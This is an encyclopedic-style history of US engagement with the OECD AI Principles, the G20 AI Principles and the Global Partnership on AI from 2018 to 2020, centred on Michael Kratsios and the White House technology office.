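# The first Trump administration and the OECD AI Principles, the G20 AI Principles and the Global Partnership on AI, 2018 to 2020

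## The White House technology office and the international forums in 2018

On 22 May 2019, the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and six other countries adopted the first intergovernmental principles on artificial intelligence (AI). The principles are set out in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and are commonly called the OECD AI Principles. A few weeks later the G20, a forum of major economies that includes China and Russia, adopted principles drawn from the same text. The United States, under the first Trump administration, helped to draft the OECD principles and endorsed both sets. Over the same period it refused to join an international AI body that Canada and France were trying to set up. It reversed that decision in May 2020, by which time the project had become the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI).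 Michael Kratsios, the White House's senior technology official, was the public face of all three decisions.

### The OECD, the G7 and the G20

The OECD is a treaty organisation based in Paris. Twenty countries, including the United States, signed its founding convention in December 1960. Its members compare economic and social policies, collect statistics and negotiate common standards. Jackson (2013) explained to the US Congress in *The Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development* that the recommendations members develop often serve as the basis for international practice. In May 2019 the organisation had 36 members. Most were European, and the others were the United States, Canada, Mexico, Chile, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Turkey. Colombia and Costa Rica have since joined, making 38. China, Russia and India are not members.

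The G7 is much smaller and looser, with no founding treaty or permanent staff. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, all of which belong to the OECD, and the European Union also takes part. One country takes the chair each year, sets the agenda, and hosts the leaders' summit and the ministerial meetings that prepare for it. Italy held the chair in 2017, Canada in 2018, France in 2019 and the United States in 2020. Canada and France therefore each had a year as chair in which to push their plan for an AI body, and the United States held the chair when it finally agreed to join.

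The G20 works in a similar way, with a yearly chair that passed from Argentina in 2018 to Japan in 2019. Its members at that time were the European Union and 19 countries: the G7 countries plus Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey. Eight of the 19 were outside the OECD in 2019. China matters most here because it belongs to the G20 but not to the G7 or the OECD. American officials needed China and Russia to agree to a text at the G20, but not at the OECD.

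### What an OECD Recommendation commits a government to

The OECD's governing body is its Council, where every member has a seat. The Council can issue Decisions, which are legally binding on all members except those that abstain, or Recommendations, which are not binding. The OECD describes a Recommendation as a political commitment to the principles in it, and expects that Adherents "will do their best to implement them". An Adherent is any state that has signed up, whether or not it belongs to the organisation. Governments have a formal duty only to consider whether the recommended measures are worth taking, and no court hears complaints or imposes penalties if they ignore a Recommendation.

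An OECD Recommendation creates no legal obligation, but the voting rules give it some weight. Under Article 6 of the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), Recommendations need the mutual agreement of all members. Each member has one vote, so a single government can block a text. A government can also abstain, in which case the Recommendation goes ahead and applies to the other members. In practice, members that do not intend to follow a Recommendation usually abstain rather than vote against it. A government's support is therefore slightly more than a courtesy, because it could have blocked the text or abstained. The lack of legal obligation was also convenient for the White House, because an American president can accept a Recommendation without asking the Senate to approve a treaty.

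The OECD's privacy guidelines are its favourite example of what such a text can do. The organisation first took up the subject in 1969, held a seminar in 1974 and a large symposium in 1977, and then convened an expert group under Michael Kirby of Australia. The Council adopted the guidelines on 23 September 1980. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980) contains eight basic principles, including that the collection of personal data should be limited, that its purpose should be specified, and that individuals should be able to see and challenge the data others hold about them. When announcing the AI principles, the OECD (2019) noted that these guidelines "underlie many privacy laws and frameworks in the United States, Europe and Asia". In a 2021 review, every Adherent that answered the organisation's questionnaire reported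 having privacy legislation.

This is the OECD's assessment of its own work, and countries that have privacy laws today might well have passed them anyway. Still, the guidelines were the first privacy principles that governments had agreed on internationally, and lawmakers could use them as a starting point. A Recommendation also leaves governments a lot of freedom. The United States was an OECD member in 1980, but in 2019 it still had no general federal privacy statute, only separate laws for areas such as health and credit. Governments that signed the AI principles in 2019 could expect the same freedom.

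### Michael Kratsios and the Office of Science and Technology Policy

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) was central to US involvement in the international AI forums. It advises the president on science and technology and coordinates the research policies of federal agencies. OSTP includes the office of the US Chief Technology Officer (CTO), a post that dates from the Obama administration and that Trump left empty for more than two years.

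Kratsios ran technology policy in the meantime. He had studied at Princeton, been a visiting scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and worked as a principal at Thiel Capital, an investment firm of the technology investor Peter Thiel. He joined the White House at the start of the administration as deputy CTO and Deputy Assistant to the President. OSTP had no confirmed director for the first two years. *Michael Kratsios Unanimously Appointed Next Chief Technology Officer*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, describes him as the office's highest-ranking political appointee until Kelvin Droegemeier became director in February 2019. His time as the senior appointee covered most of the period in which experts and governments worked on the OECD principles.

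Later accounts often give Kratsios the wrong title. Trump announced his nomination as CTO in March 2019, and a photo caption in Axios' *After 2 years, Trump announces pick for U.S. chief technology officer* (2019) and some reports of the OECD meeting in May call him CTO before he held the post. The White House's *Speeches, Testimony, and Interviews* credits his remarks on the OECD principles of 22 May 2019 to the "Deputy Assistant to the President for Technology Policy", and first calls him CTO in an entry for September. On 1 August 2019 the Senate confirmed him as "an Associate Director" of OSTP, not as CTO, according to the Congressional Record (2019). He was designated CTO afterwards, as Next TV's *Senate Confirms New Trump Administration CTO* explained. Kratsios returned to the White House in Trump's second term, and the Senate confirmed him as director of OSTP in March 2025 by 74 votes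 to 25, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Aide Who Will Lead AI Policy Wins Senate Confirmation* (2025).

His official biography, the White House's *Michael Kratsios*, names six international meetings at which he headed the US delegation.

| Year | Meeting | Host |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | G7 technology ministers | Italy |
| 2018 | G7 technology ministers | Canada |
| 2018 | G20 digital economy ministers | Argentina |
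| 2019 | G7 technology ministers | France |
| 2019 | OECD Council at ministerial level | Paris |
| 2019 | G20 digital economy ministers | Japan |

All six took place before the Senate vote. Two of them had produced texts on AI before the OECD's experts first met in September 2018. The ministers in Italy agreed a document on the benefits they expected from AI, and those in Canada issued a joint statement linking economic growth from AI with public trust and inclusive development. Neither text went into much detail, but they show the administration was willing to sign general language about AI well before the OECD talks.

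Kratsios's aims for these meetings are fairly clear from the first one, in Turin. According to *Deputy U.S. Chief Technology Officer at the G7 ICT and Industry Ministerial*, he used the closing press conference to welcome the G7's support for open markets and the free flow of information across borders. He also welcomed its opposition to data localisation, meaning laws that make companies store data in the country where they collect it, and said that entrepreneurs know from experience how regulation can "either assist or destroy" their work. These positions suited the United States, whose companies already sold digital services all over the world and wanted as few obstacles abroad as possible.

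### The American AI Initiative

At home, the administration's AI policy was to put more emphasis on research, introduce few new rules and remove old ones that stood in the way. Trump formalized this policy in the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) on 11 February 2019, three months before the OECD adopted its principles. The order set up the American AI Initiative, a coordinated strategy for federal agencies. Several of its proposals dated from a White House meeting on AI in spring 2018.

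Trump told agencies to treat AI research as a priority in their budgets for 2020 and later years, and to give researchers access to more federal data and computing power. The order specified no amount of funding, and all of it was subject to congressional appropriations. Kyle Wiggers of VentureBeat called the initiative "too little, too late" and compared it with France's plan to spend €1.5 billion and South Korea's to spend 2.2 trillion won, or about $1.95 billion.

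The order gave the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, 180 days to issue a memorandum guiding all agencies on whether and how to regulate AI. The memorandum also had to cover ways to reduce barriers to the use of AI while protecting civil liberties, privacy and "American values". Agencies with regulatory powers then had to submit plans for following it. The starting assumption was that existing rules might be holding AI back. The White House did not publish a draft for comment until January 2020, about five months after the final version was due.

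The last of the order's five guiding principles calls on the United States to promote "an international environment that supports American AI research and innovation" and foreign markets open to American AI companies. It also calls for protecting the country's technological advantage and keeping critical AI technologies from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". Elsewhere the order mentions research with foreign partners and allies, and the development of international technical standards.

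Wiggers wrote that the initiative failed to address multinational collaboration at all, which the text of the order does not support. But the White House overstated the role of engagement with like-minded partners when, in an account of its AI work from late 2020, it called this "a key pillar" of the initiative. The order has separate sections on research spending, data, regulation, the workforce and the protection of American technology, most of them with deadlines, but none on diplomacy. It does not mention the OECD, the G7 or the G20, and it contains no instruction to seek common principles with anyone. The clause permitted the diplomacy that followed but did not require it, and it defined the purpose of such diplomacy as an advantage for American research and companies.

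### An administration wary of multilateral agreements

Few people expected this White House to reach agreements with other governments. On 1 June 2017 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change. On 9 June 2018 he withdrew his support for the closing statement of the G7 summit in Canada, hours after the other leaders had published it, over a trade dispute with the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau. Less than three months earlier, Kratsios's delegation had joined the G7 statement on AI, also in Canada and under Canada's chairmanship.

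In May 2019, the United States declined to sign the Christchurch Call but signed the OECD principles a week later. The Call was a set of voluntary commitments by governments and technology companies to curb terrorist content online. New Zealand and France drew it up after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and broadcast part of the attack online. They launched it on 15 May in Paris, where the OECD principles were also signed. Pressman and Lashinsky (2019) noted the contrast at the time in *Trump's Smart Move on Artificial Intelligence*. They considered the OECD text "mostly fluffy stuff", though better than no agreement, and attributed the decision to sign to Kratsios's influence.

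He may well have mattered, but the two reporters offered no evidence about who persuaded whom, and other explanations fit too. The OECD principles' lack of legal force cannot fully explain US support, since the White House stayed out of the Christchurch Call, which was not binding either. The Call concerned what people may post and what platforms should take down, and the White House cited freedom of speech as a reason for not joining. The OECD text raised no comparable difficulty, and much of it matched what the administration already wanted to do.

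The choice of forum probably helped as well. Fiona Alexander, who ran international affairs at the Commerce Department's telecommunications and internet agency, gave the official reasoning on the day of adoption in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (Alexander, 2019). She wrote that many groups were working on AI policy, but that the OECD was unique because its members shared democratic values and a commitment to innovation. She called it a place where the United States could "continue to promote a pro-innovation agenda". Her argument was for one organisation with a restricted membership, and it does not apply as easily to the G20, where China has a seat, or to a new body designed in Ottawa and Paris.

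## Agreeing the OECD Recommendation and the G20 AI Principles, 2018 to 2019

The OECD had worked on AI for about two years before American officials showed much interest. It held a forum on the subject in 2016 and co-hosted an international conference with Japan's communications ministry in October 2017. Jerry Sheehan, an OECD director, later told Japan SPOTLIGHT that the work had started "with a good push from Japan".

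After the conference, OECD staff presented their plans, including a possible Recommendation, to the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), where member governments negotiate the organisation's texts on digital matters. A note by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists eleven countries and the European Union as supporters. The United States is not on the list, but it may have stayed quiet rather than objected, since the members agreed on the direction of the work. Like the United States, Japan wanted a permissive text. Its delegates warned that a Recommendation must not be regulatory or binding in a way that would discourage AI development.

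### Four meetings of experts

In May 2018 CDEP agreed to set up an expert group, known as AIGO, to work out what a set of AI principles should cover. CDEP aimed to have a draft Recommendation in 2019. The group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. Wonki Min, a vice-minister at South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, chaired both AIGO and CDEP.

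The OECD's list of members includes three US government officials, but not Kratsios. Adam Murray was an international affairs officer at the State Department, and Fiona Alexander came from the Commerce Department. Jim Kurose headed computer science at the National Science Foundation and was also OSTP's assistant director for AI.

Kurose co-moderated a subgroup on the "AI system lifecycle" with Nozha Boujemaa of the French research institute Inria. The lifecycle runs from design and data collection through testing to everyday operation. The Recommendation defines it, and several of the principles apply to every stage. Kurose's work in the subgroup appears to be the most specific contribution by a US official on the public record.

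Other members came from American organisations, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Harvard, MIT and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy campaign group. They did not represent the administration, and EPIC and Microsoft could be expected to want different things. Nobody represented China, but Russia, which is not an OECD member, had two participants: Andrey Ignatyev of the Ministry of Economic Development and Konstantin Vishnevskiy of a research institute at the Higher School of Economics.

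AIGO first met in Paris in September 2018. It returned there on 12 November for a session of eight or nine hours, in which the experts settled on two sets of principles, one general and one for policymakers. They held their third meeting at MIT in January 2019, alongside a conference on AI policy, and their last in Dubai on 8 and 9 February. Javier Juárez Mojica, a Mexican telecommunications regulator who co-moderated the subgroup on defining AI, told his colleagues in *Informe que presenta el Comisionado Javier Juárez Mojica* (2019) that the experts in Dubai went through the whole text in detail and approved it in general terms.

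Osamu Sudoh, a University of Tokyo professor and one of Japan's two main experts in AIGO, described the American delegation's attitude to a Japanese government panel on 13 December 2018. According to the minutes, the Japanese Cabinet Office's *第８回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), he said that the United States had not been keen on a Recommendation at the first meeting but had become strongly cooperative from the second meeting onwards. This is one person's impression, but Sudoh attended the meetings, spoke only a month after the second one and had no obvious reason to misdescribe the Americans.

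Sudoh did not explain the change. *US to endorse new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (Delcker, 2019) said that US officials had reportedly stepped up their cooperation because they feared that the European Union's new privacy rules would become a global standard. On this account, they wanted AI principles to be written outside the EU. But Delcker named no source. The privacy rules also took effect in May 2018, so they cannot on their own explain a change between September and November.

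A March 2019 speech by David Redl, who led the Commerce Department agency where Alexander worked, suggests a related explanation. In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Redl at Going Digital*, Redl (2019) complained of "a fracturing landscape of privacy regulations" abroad. He also said that the agency had asked for views on its international priorities in summer 2018, and that the replies had persuaded it to concentrate on the OECD and a similar forum for Pacific economies. The timing fits Sudoh's account a little better, although Redl did not connect the consultation with AIGO.

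### From the experts' paper to a government text

After Dubai, OECD staff used the experts' paper to write a draft Recommendation, which governments then negotiated in CDEP. The committee approved a final draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019 and sent it to the OECD Council.

In his speech ten days later, Redl called the process "a hard fought negotiation for the United States", with a lot of give-and-take. This is good evidence that American officials took the text seriously and did not get everything they wanted. He did not say which passages they had contested.

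The Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May, when ministers from the member countries met in Paris. All 36 members signed up, together with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, for a total of 42 countries.

### The principles and recommendations of 2019

The Recommendation has two main sections. Section 1 contains five principles for everyone involved in AI, especially "AI actors", which it defines as those who play an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, including organisations that use the system. Section 2 contains five recommendations to governments. The headings below are from the 2019 text, each with a summary of its main content.

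| No. | Heading | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Use AI to benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequalities and protecting the natural environment |
| 1.2 | Human-centred values and fairness | Respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and build in safeguards such as "capacity for human determination" |
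| 1.3 | Transparency and explainability | Make people aware that they are dealing with AI, and enable those it affects to understand an outcome and challenge it |
| 1.4 | Robustness, security and safety | Keep systems safe in normal use and foreseeable misuse, make their decisions traceable and manage risks at each stage |
| 1.5 | Accountability | Take responsibility for the proper functioning of AI systems and for following the other principles |
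| 2.1 | Investing in AI research and development | Consider long-term public investment, including in open datasets, and encourage private investment |
| 2.2 | Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI | Develop infrastructure and ways of sharing data and knowledge |
| 2.3 | Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI | Help systems move from research into use, allow controlled testing, and review and adapt regulation |
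| 2.4 | Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Teach people the skills they need, support displaced workers and share the benefits fairly |
| 2.5 | International co-operation for trustworthy AI | Work together on knowledge, technical standards and ways of measuring AI |

Most of these provisions leave a lot of room for judgement. Safeguards need only be "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of art", and governments "should consider" public investment. The text also leaves open whether AI needs binding rules. Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's digital economy policy division, told Delcker that it was "completely premature to know whether and what to regulate".

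The Council instructed CDEP to produce practical guidance, with a progress report by the end of 2019, to report on implementation within five years, and to take account of AI work in other international bodies. In its background notes to the Recommendation, the OECD included the Canadian and French plan for an International Panel on AI in that work. Any new panel would therefore have to work alongside an organisation that already had instructions to continue its own work on AI, and the White House later objected to the panel partly on the ground of duplication.

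### Kratsios's speech in Paris

Kratsios spoke about the principles at the OECD's annual public forum in Paris. The White House lists the speech under 22 May, but he told the audience that the principles would be unveiled "tomorrow", so he must have given it on 21 May. LittleSis, a database of links between influential people, has the full text.

Kratsios said that the Recommendation called for "flexible, light touch policy environments" that support basic research and encourage innovation and competition. The Recommendation does not contain the words "light touch". The nearest passage is in recommendation 2.3, under which governments should "review and adapt, as appropriate, their policy and regulatory frameworks" to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI. That purpose gives his reading some support. Governments can adapt their rules by removing some, as the White House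 intended, or by adding new ones if they think that people will not otherwise trust or buy AI products. The preamble also mentions that "new approaches" may be needed. EU countries that had signed the Recommendation adopted a binding AI law in 2024 and remained Adherents.

The values Kratsios listed in his speech also differ from those in the Recommendation. He named individual dignity, freedom, privacy and the rule of law, along with intellectual property and "free, fair, and reciprocal markets". Principle 1.2 also lists freedom, dignity and privacy, but it includes non-discrimination and equality, diversity, fairness, social justice and "internationally recognised labour rights", none of which Kratsios mentioned. The Recommendation refers to intellectual property only in the preamble, as one of several areas where existing law applies to AI, and has nothing about reciprocal markets, a phrase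 from the administration's trade policy.

Kratsios was similarly selective about work and inequality. He praised the emphasis on lifelong education and training, which appears in recommendation 2.4. The same recommendation also calls for a "fair transition" for workers, support for those who lose their jobs to AI, and "social dialogue", which normally means talks between employers, unions and governments. The first principle lists reducing "economic, social, gender and other inequalities" as an example of a beneficial outcome.

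Kratsios's short speech at the launch made the Recommendation sound more deregulatory than it is. He did not dwell on the parts that his government liked least, and he had no obligation to, but the United States accepted those parts too.

### Whether the text followed the American AI Initiative

Later in the speech, Kratsios described the American AI Initiative and added, "Those policies should sound familiar." He said he was pleased that the OECD text addressed so many of the same issues. Redl had already called the text "largely aligned" with Trump's executive order, and Alexander wrote on the day of adoption that the text "aligns with" the order.

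The order and the OECD Recommendation both favour research spending, access to data, training for workers, technical standards and public trust, but they also differ substantially. The Recommendation has passages on inequality, social justice and labour rights that have no counterpart in the order, and it does not share the order's aim of protecting an American technological advantage from rivals.

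None of the three officials said outright that the OECD had copied the order, and the dates make copying very unlikely. AIGO began work in September 2018 and fixed the two-part structure in November. It approved its text in general on 9 February 2019, two days before Trump signed the order.

The dates do not rule out American influence. CDEP negotiated the final wording after the order had appeared, and American delegates could have used the order as a guide to what Washington would accept. Ideas that went into the order were also circulating in the White House from spring 2018, and Kurose belonged to both OSTP and AIGO. The OECD talks could equally have influenced the order. The simplest explanation is that research, data and skills were AI priorities for nearly every government in 2018, so two policy documents on AI would have resembled each other in any case.

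### How far the American role can be documented

In Paris, Kratsios said that the United States had worked with its partners to "advance discussions and draft the principles". The evidence supports this. Three American officials sat on AIGO, one of them co-moderated a subgroup, and the US government negotiated over the text in CDEP. Carblanc, who oversaw the work at the OECD, also told Delcker that "the U.S. was interested in pursuing this". Kratsios's remark that the United States had "long welcomed" the OECD's work is harder to reconcile with Sudoh's account of the first meeting.

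Nine months later, Kratsios and his deputy Lynne Parker made a stronger claim in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), a progress report on the policy's first year. They wrote that the administration had "led the development of the first international statement on AI Principles", but gave no details of who had led what.

There appears to be no public record of which delegation proposed which clause, and the known facts do not suggest that the United States led the work. A South Korean official chaired both the expert group and the committee, and OECD staff wrote the draft. Japan had pushed for the work from the beginning, when the United States was not among the governments recorded as supporting it. American officials may have been decisive in the closed CDEP negotiations, but there is no published evidence of this.

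Several other participants claimed credit. *Prof. Hirano and Prof. Sudoh attend the meeting* (2019), from Chuo University in Japan, attributes the start of the OECD's work partly to Sudoh and his colleague Susumu Hirano, who had presented Japan's draft guidelines at the OECD. On the day of adoption, the United States Council for International Business said it was "honored" that its members had played "a direct role in shaping principles" and pleased that the principles were "not prescriptive" (USCIB 2019). Civil society groups played "a key role", according to EPIC's *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019). These claims are compatible, since more than 50 people worked on the text, but they make it hard to credit a single leader.

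### The G20 version and the later revisions

OECD officials wanted support from outside the organisation's membership. Shortly before the Council adopted the Recommendation, Delcker reported that the officials hoped to persuade G20 countries, including China, to back the principles "in one form or another". Japan's G20 chairmanship in 2019 helped, because Japan had promoted the OECD work from the start.

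The G20's trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June, less than three weeks after the OECD adoption. They attached the G20 AI Principles to their joint statement. This was the G20's first agreement on AI principles, as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications notes in *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy*.

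The document reproduces both sections of the OECD text almost word for word and acknowledges the source in a footnote. But in its opening sentence, the G20 (2019) "supports" the principles in Section 1 and only "takes note of" the recommendations in Section 2, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without endorsing them. The ministers therefore supported the principles for those who build and use AI, but not the recommendations to governments on research funding, regulation, displaced workers and international cooperation.

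The G20 version also lacks the OECD's definitions and monitoring arrangements. The OECD defines "AI actors" to include any organisation that operates an AI system, which would cover a police force or a ministry. Without that definition, a government that signed only the G20 text could more easily argue that the principles were meant for companies.

Argentina and Brazil had already signed the OECD Recommendation. Six other G20 countries had not (China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa), but all six accepted the G20 text. China's agreement was the most surprising. When the OECD principles came out, MIT Technology Review said they seemed to contrast with the use of AI in China, especially for face recognition and the surveillance of ethnic groups. China and Russia both supported a text under which AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values".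 The text was easy to accept because it had no legal force or monitoring, so their agreement is weak evidence that either government meant to change its practices. The governments that asked for the softer wording on Section 2 have not been publicly identified. China and Russia are obvious candidates, but others may have wanted it too.

The G20 leaders welcomed the principles at their summit in Osaka at the end of June. Kratsios had led the US delegation at Tsukuba, and the White House later said that the United States had worked with other G7 and G20 governments "to adopt similar AI principles". Little else is on record about the American role. The United States agreed to the text, as every other member did, but the document came from the OECD and Japan chaired the meeting that approved it.

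The OECD has since revised its own text twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the definition covers generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images). In May 2024 it added passages on disinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability, and on ensuring that people can override, repair or shut down a system that behaves dangerously.

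## Why the United States stayed out of the Global Partnership on AI, December 2018 to early 2020

Another international AI project was under way in 2018 alongside the OECD principles. On 7 June, just before the G7 summit in Canada, Justin Trudeau and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for an "international study group" on AI. The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives the group's purpose as understanding and sharing research results and best practices. In December, at a G7 conference on AI, the two governments announced a mandate for the group and named it the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI).

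### A climate panel for AI

Canada and France modelled the IPAI on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body whose experts assess climate research for governments. The IPCC cannot regulate emissions, but its reports have helped governments agree on the basic science. Under the mandate released by the Prime Minister of Canada, the new panel would write reports and assessments when its members asked for them. It would also set up working groups and look for gaps in the AI work of the OECD, the G20 and others. The eight suggested themes included data privacy, trust, the future of work, and "Governance, Laws and Justice".

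The mandate gave the panel no power to make rules. Its advice would not bind governments, and it could not regulate companies, as Tom Simonite of WIRED pointed out in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (2020). But its analysis was supposed to "guide AI policy development". The comparison with the IPCC may also have counted against the panel in Washington, since Trump had announced 18 months earlier that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. That is only a guess, because officials later raised different objections in public.

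### France's year in the G7 chair

France took over the G7 chair in 2019 and kept pushing for the panel. The G7 digital ministers met in Paris on 15 May, and Kratsios headed the US delegation. According to the G7 *Chair's Summary*, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, India and the European Union expressed interest in the panel. Together with Canada and France, this group included every G7 member except the United States.

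The next day Canada and France released a draft declaration for governments that wanted to take part. The Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains ten "shared values", including human rights, diversity, transparency, accountability, innovation and scientific collaboration. It also refers to protecting the free market. The passage closest to regulation calls for "sound data protection, digital security, and robust privacy and ethical frameworks". Six days later the United States signed the OECD Recommendation, accepting many of the same values. The values are therefore unlikely to have been the main obstacle. But the declaration, unlike the OECD text, also committed participants to work through a new organisation.

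The two governments planned to launch the panel at the G7 leaders' summit in Biarritz that August, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). Instead, the leaders only "acknowledge" the project in the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), under its new name, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The new name no longer recalled the climate panel, whether or not that was the purpose. The strategy also repeats the Canadian and French formula about AI "grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth". It was issued in the name of the G7 leaders, including Trump, so the United States accepted the project's stated aims without committing to join.

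Canada and France carried on, and in September Canada promised C$10 million over five years for a centre of expertise in Montreal, to which Quebec added C$5 million (Byrd, *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report*, 2020). By November the plan was much more detailed. Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019) described a ruling council that included ministers, a steering committee and a yearly meeting of experts. The OECD would be the secretariat, and centres in Montreal and Paris would support four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

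In January 2020, WIRED reported that six of the G7 countries were "on board" and that the United States was the only holdout. A Canadian government spokesperson said that the six and several other countries were meeting every two weeks and hoped to launch GPAI in "early 2020". "On board" may have overstated Japan's position. Koichi Akaishi, Japan's vice minister for innovation policy, had told Science|Business in November that his government was not yet taking part in the negotiations because the idea was "not so clear for us", though Japan may have joined the talks in the following weeks. The United States was the only G7 country openly opposed.

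### The objection that GPAI would be too heavy-handed

Lynne Parker, the deputy CTO, told Simonite that the group "could be too heavy-handed". She said it was unethical to "hamper and squash down" AI development to the point where people did not want to use the technology. Kratsios made a related complaint in May 2020, just after the United States changed its position, in Fox News' *US technology chief warns China twisting AI to target critics*. He said the plan had been "overly focused on regulation" and had given too little attention to research, development and commercialisation.

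Taken literally, Parker's objection was weak, because a body that writes reports at its members' request cannot squash an industry. As a member, the United States could have requested reports on subjects it cared about and ignored any advice it disliked, as it could under the OECD Recommendation. Staying out also gave American companies little protection. Kay Mathiesen, who works on computer ethics at Northeastern University, said in Press Trust of India's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* that because the companies operate worldwide, they might have had to follow rules developed by the rest of the G7 anyway.

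The objection makes more sense as a worry about what governments would do with GPAI's advice. The OECD's privacy guidelines were not binding either, and lawmakers in many countries built on them. Macron had also given the White House some reason to expect that GPAI would lead to regulation. At the end of October 2019, France held a Global Forum on AI for Humanity in Paris, partly to help choose the new body's priorities. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor who attended, described GPAI in *The Global Forum on AI for Humanity* (2019) as part of a French effort to lead on a new regulatory framework, a "third way" distinct from the approaches of China and the United States. He wrote that Macron "took numerous opportunities to criticize global technology companies", and that the companies were almost entirely absent.

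Geist supported global discussions on AI policy, so he had no obvious reason to make the project sound more regulatory than it was. Macron himself described GPAI's goal more mildly, as "to foster debate and hopefully reach a consensus on key issues". But an American official could reasonably have concluded from the forum that Macron had in mind a different consensus from the one the White House wanted.

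The French reply to Parker did little to remove this worry. Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, raised GPAI with Kratsios in Washington in December 2019, and later told WIRED that there was "a common consensus but for one country". He said he understood the concern about slowing American technology companies, but pointed to China's use of facial recognition and other technologies to strengthen its security apparatus. He argued that keeping such a model out of western countries required "some rules that must be common".

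O's argument appealed to a belief the Americans already held, since the United States had itself imposed sanctions on Chinese AI companies over surveillance. But GPAI, as planned, could not set common rules. Either O expected it to lead to such rules, which would confirm Parker's fear, or it would not do what he described.

Kratsios's complaint about commercialisation fits the original plan better than the later one. None of the eight themes suggested in December 2018 was about developing AI or bringing it to market, although "Acceptance and Adoption of AI" came close. By November 2019, a quarter of the planned working groups covered innovation and commercialisation. It is not clear whether Canada and France added this to win over the United States. Two months later, Parker still called the project too restrictive.

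### The objection that GPAI would duplicate the OECD

Parker also told WIRED that GPAI seemed likely to duplicate work already under way at the OECD. The OECD had a network of AI experts advising its members, and it had principles that she did not consider too restrictive. It was also building an online database of AI policies in dozens of countries, which it hoped to launch in February 2020.

This was the better objection, because two groups of experts writing about the same subjects for mostly the same governments would waste time and money even if GPAI had no power. The 2018 mandate partly addressed it, since the panel was supposed to draw on the work of the OECD and other organisations, identify gaps and "maximise coordination". But the panel would also do its own work, and the mandate gave the OECD no part in running the panel.

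By the time Parker spoke, however, Canada and France had largely answered the concern about duplication. They told WIRED that the OECD would partly support GPAI, which they had designed to complement the OECD's other AI programmes. As secretariat, the OECD could see where the work of its own experts overlapped with that of GPAI's. American officials had also praised the OECD in May 2019 as the right place for this work. Some duplication was still likely, given GPAI's own council, committees and research centres. But GPAI could offer full membership to India, which had expressed interest and did not belong to the OECD.

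Some of the project's supporters were concerned instead about its independence. *Nature*'s editorial *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019) called for the group to be supported and "shielded from undue influence". A ruling council that included ministers was not an obvious way to shield it, but it did give governments, including a sceptical one, more control over what the experts did.

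### Kratsios in Lisbon

On 7 November 2019, about a week after Macron's forum, Kratsios gave a speech mainly about China at the Web Summit, a large technology conference in Lisbon. He said the Chinese government had "built an advanced authoritarian state by twisting technology", and that without action its influence would undermine the freedoms of "all citizens of the world". According to The Hill's *Trump tech chief criticizes Chinese surveillance in first major international remarks*, he accused the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei of espionage and criticised countries that were considering Chinese suppliers for 5G mobile networks or AI. The European Union had so far declined to ban Huawei's equipment entirely.

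"We cannot do this without Europe and our allies around the world," Kratsios said in the speech (MeriTalk, 2019). He accepted that the allies might not "see eye to eye on every aspect of technology policy", but said they agreed on the most important principles. He also praised his government's "light-touch" approach and rejected "preemptive, overly-burdensome, and innovation-killing regulations". MeriTalk's report, the fullest account of the speech, contains no mention of GPAI.

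### The regulatory guidance of January 2020

The White House published its long-delayed draft *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* on 7 January 2020, the day after WIRED reported Parker's objections. In it, Russell Vought (2020), the acting director of the Office of Management and Budget, told the heads of federal agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach" that held AI to an impossibly high standard. They should consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. They should also compare an AI system's costs and benefits with those of whatever it would replace, so an imperfect system might be acceptable if the existing one was worse.

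The draft has ten principles, several of which are similar to those in the OECD text. They include public trust, fairness and non-discrimination, transparency, and safety and security. Vought acknowledged that AI could threaten privacy and civil liberties, and he did not rule out regulation. But he suggested that agencies first consider alternatives such as pilot programmes, guidance for particular industries and voluntary standards. He also wrote that agencies could in some circumstances use their authority to deal with burdensome state laws.

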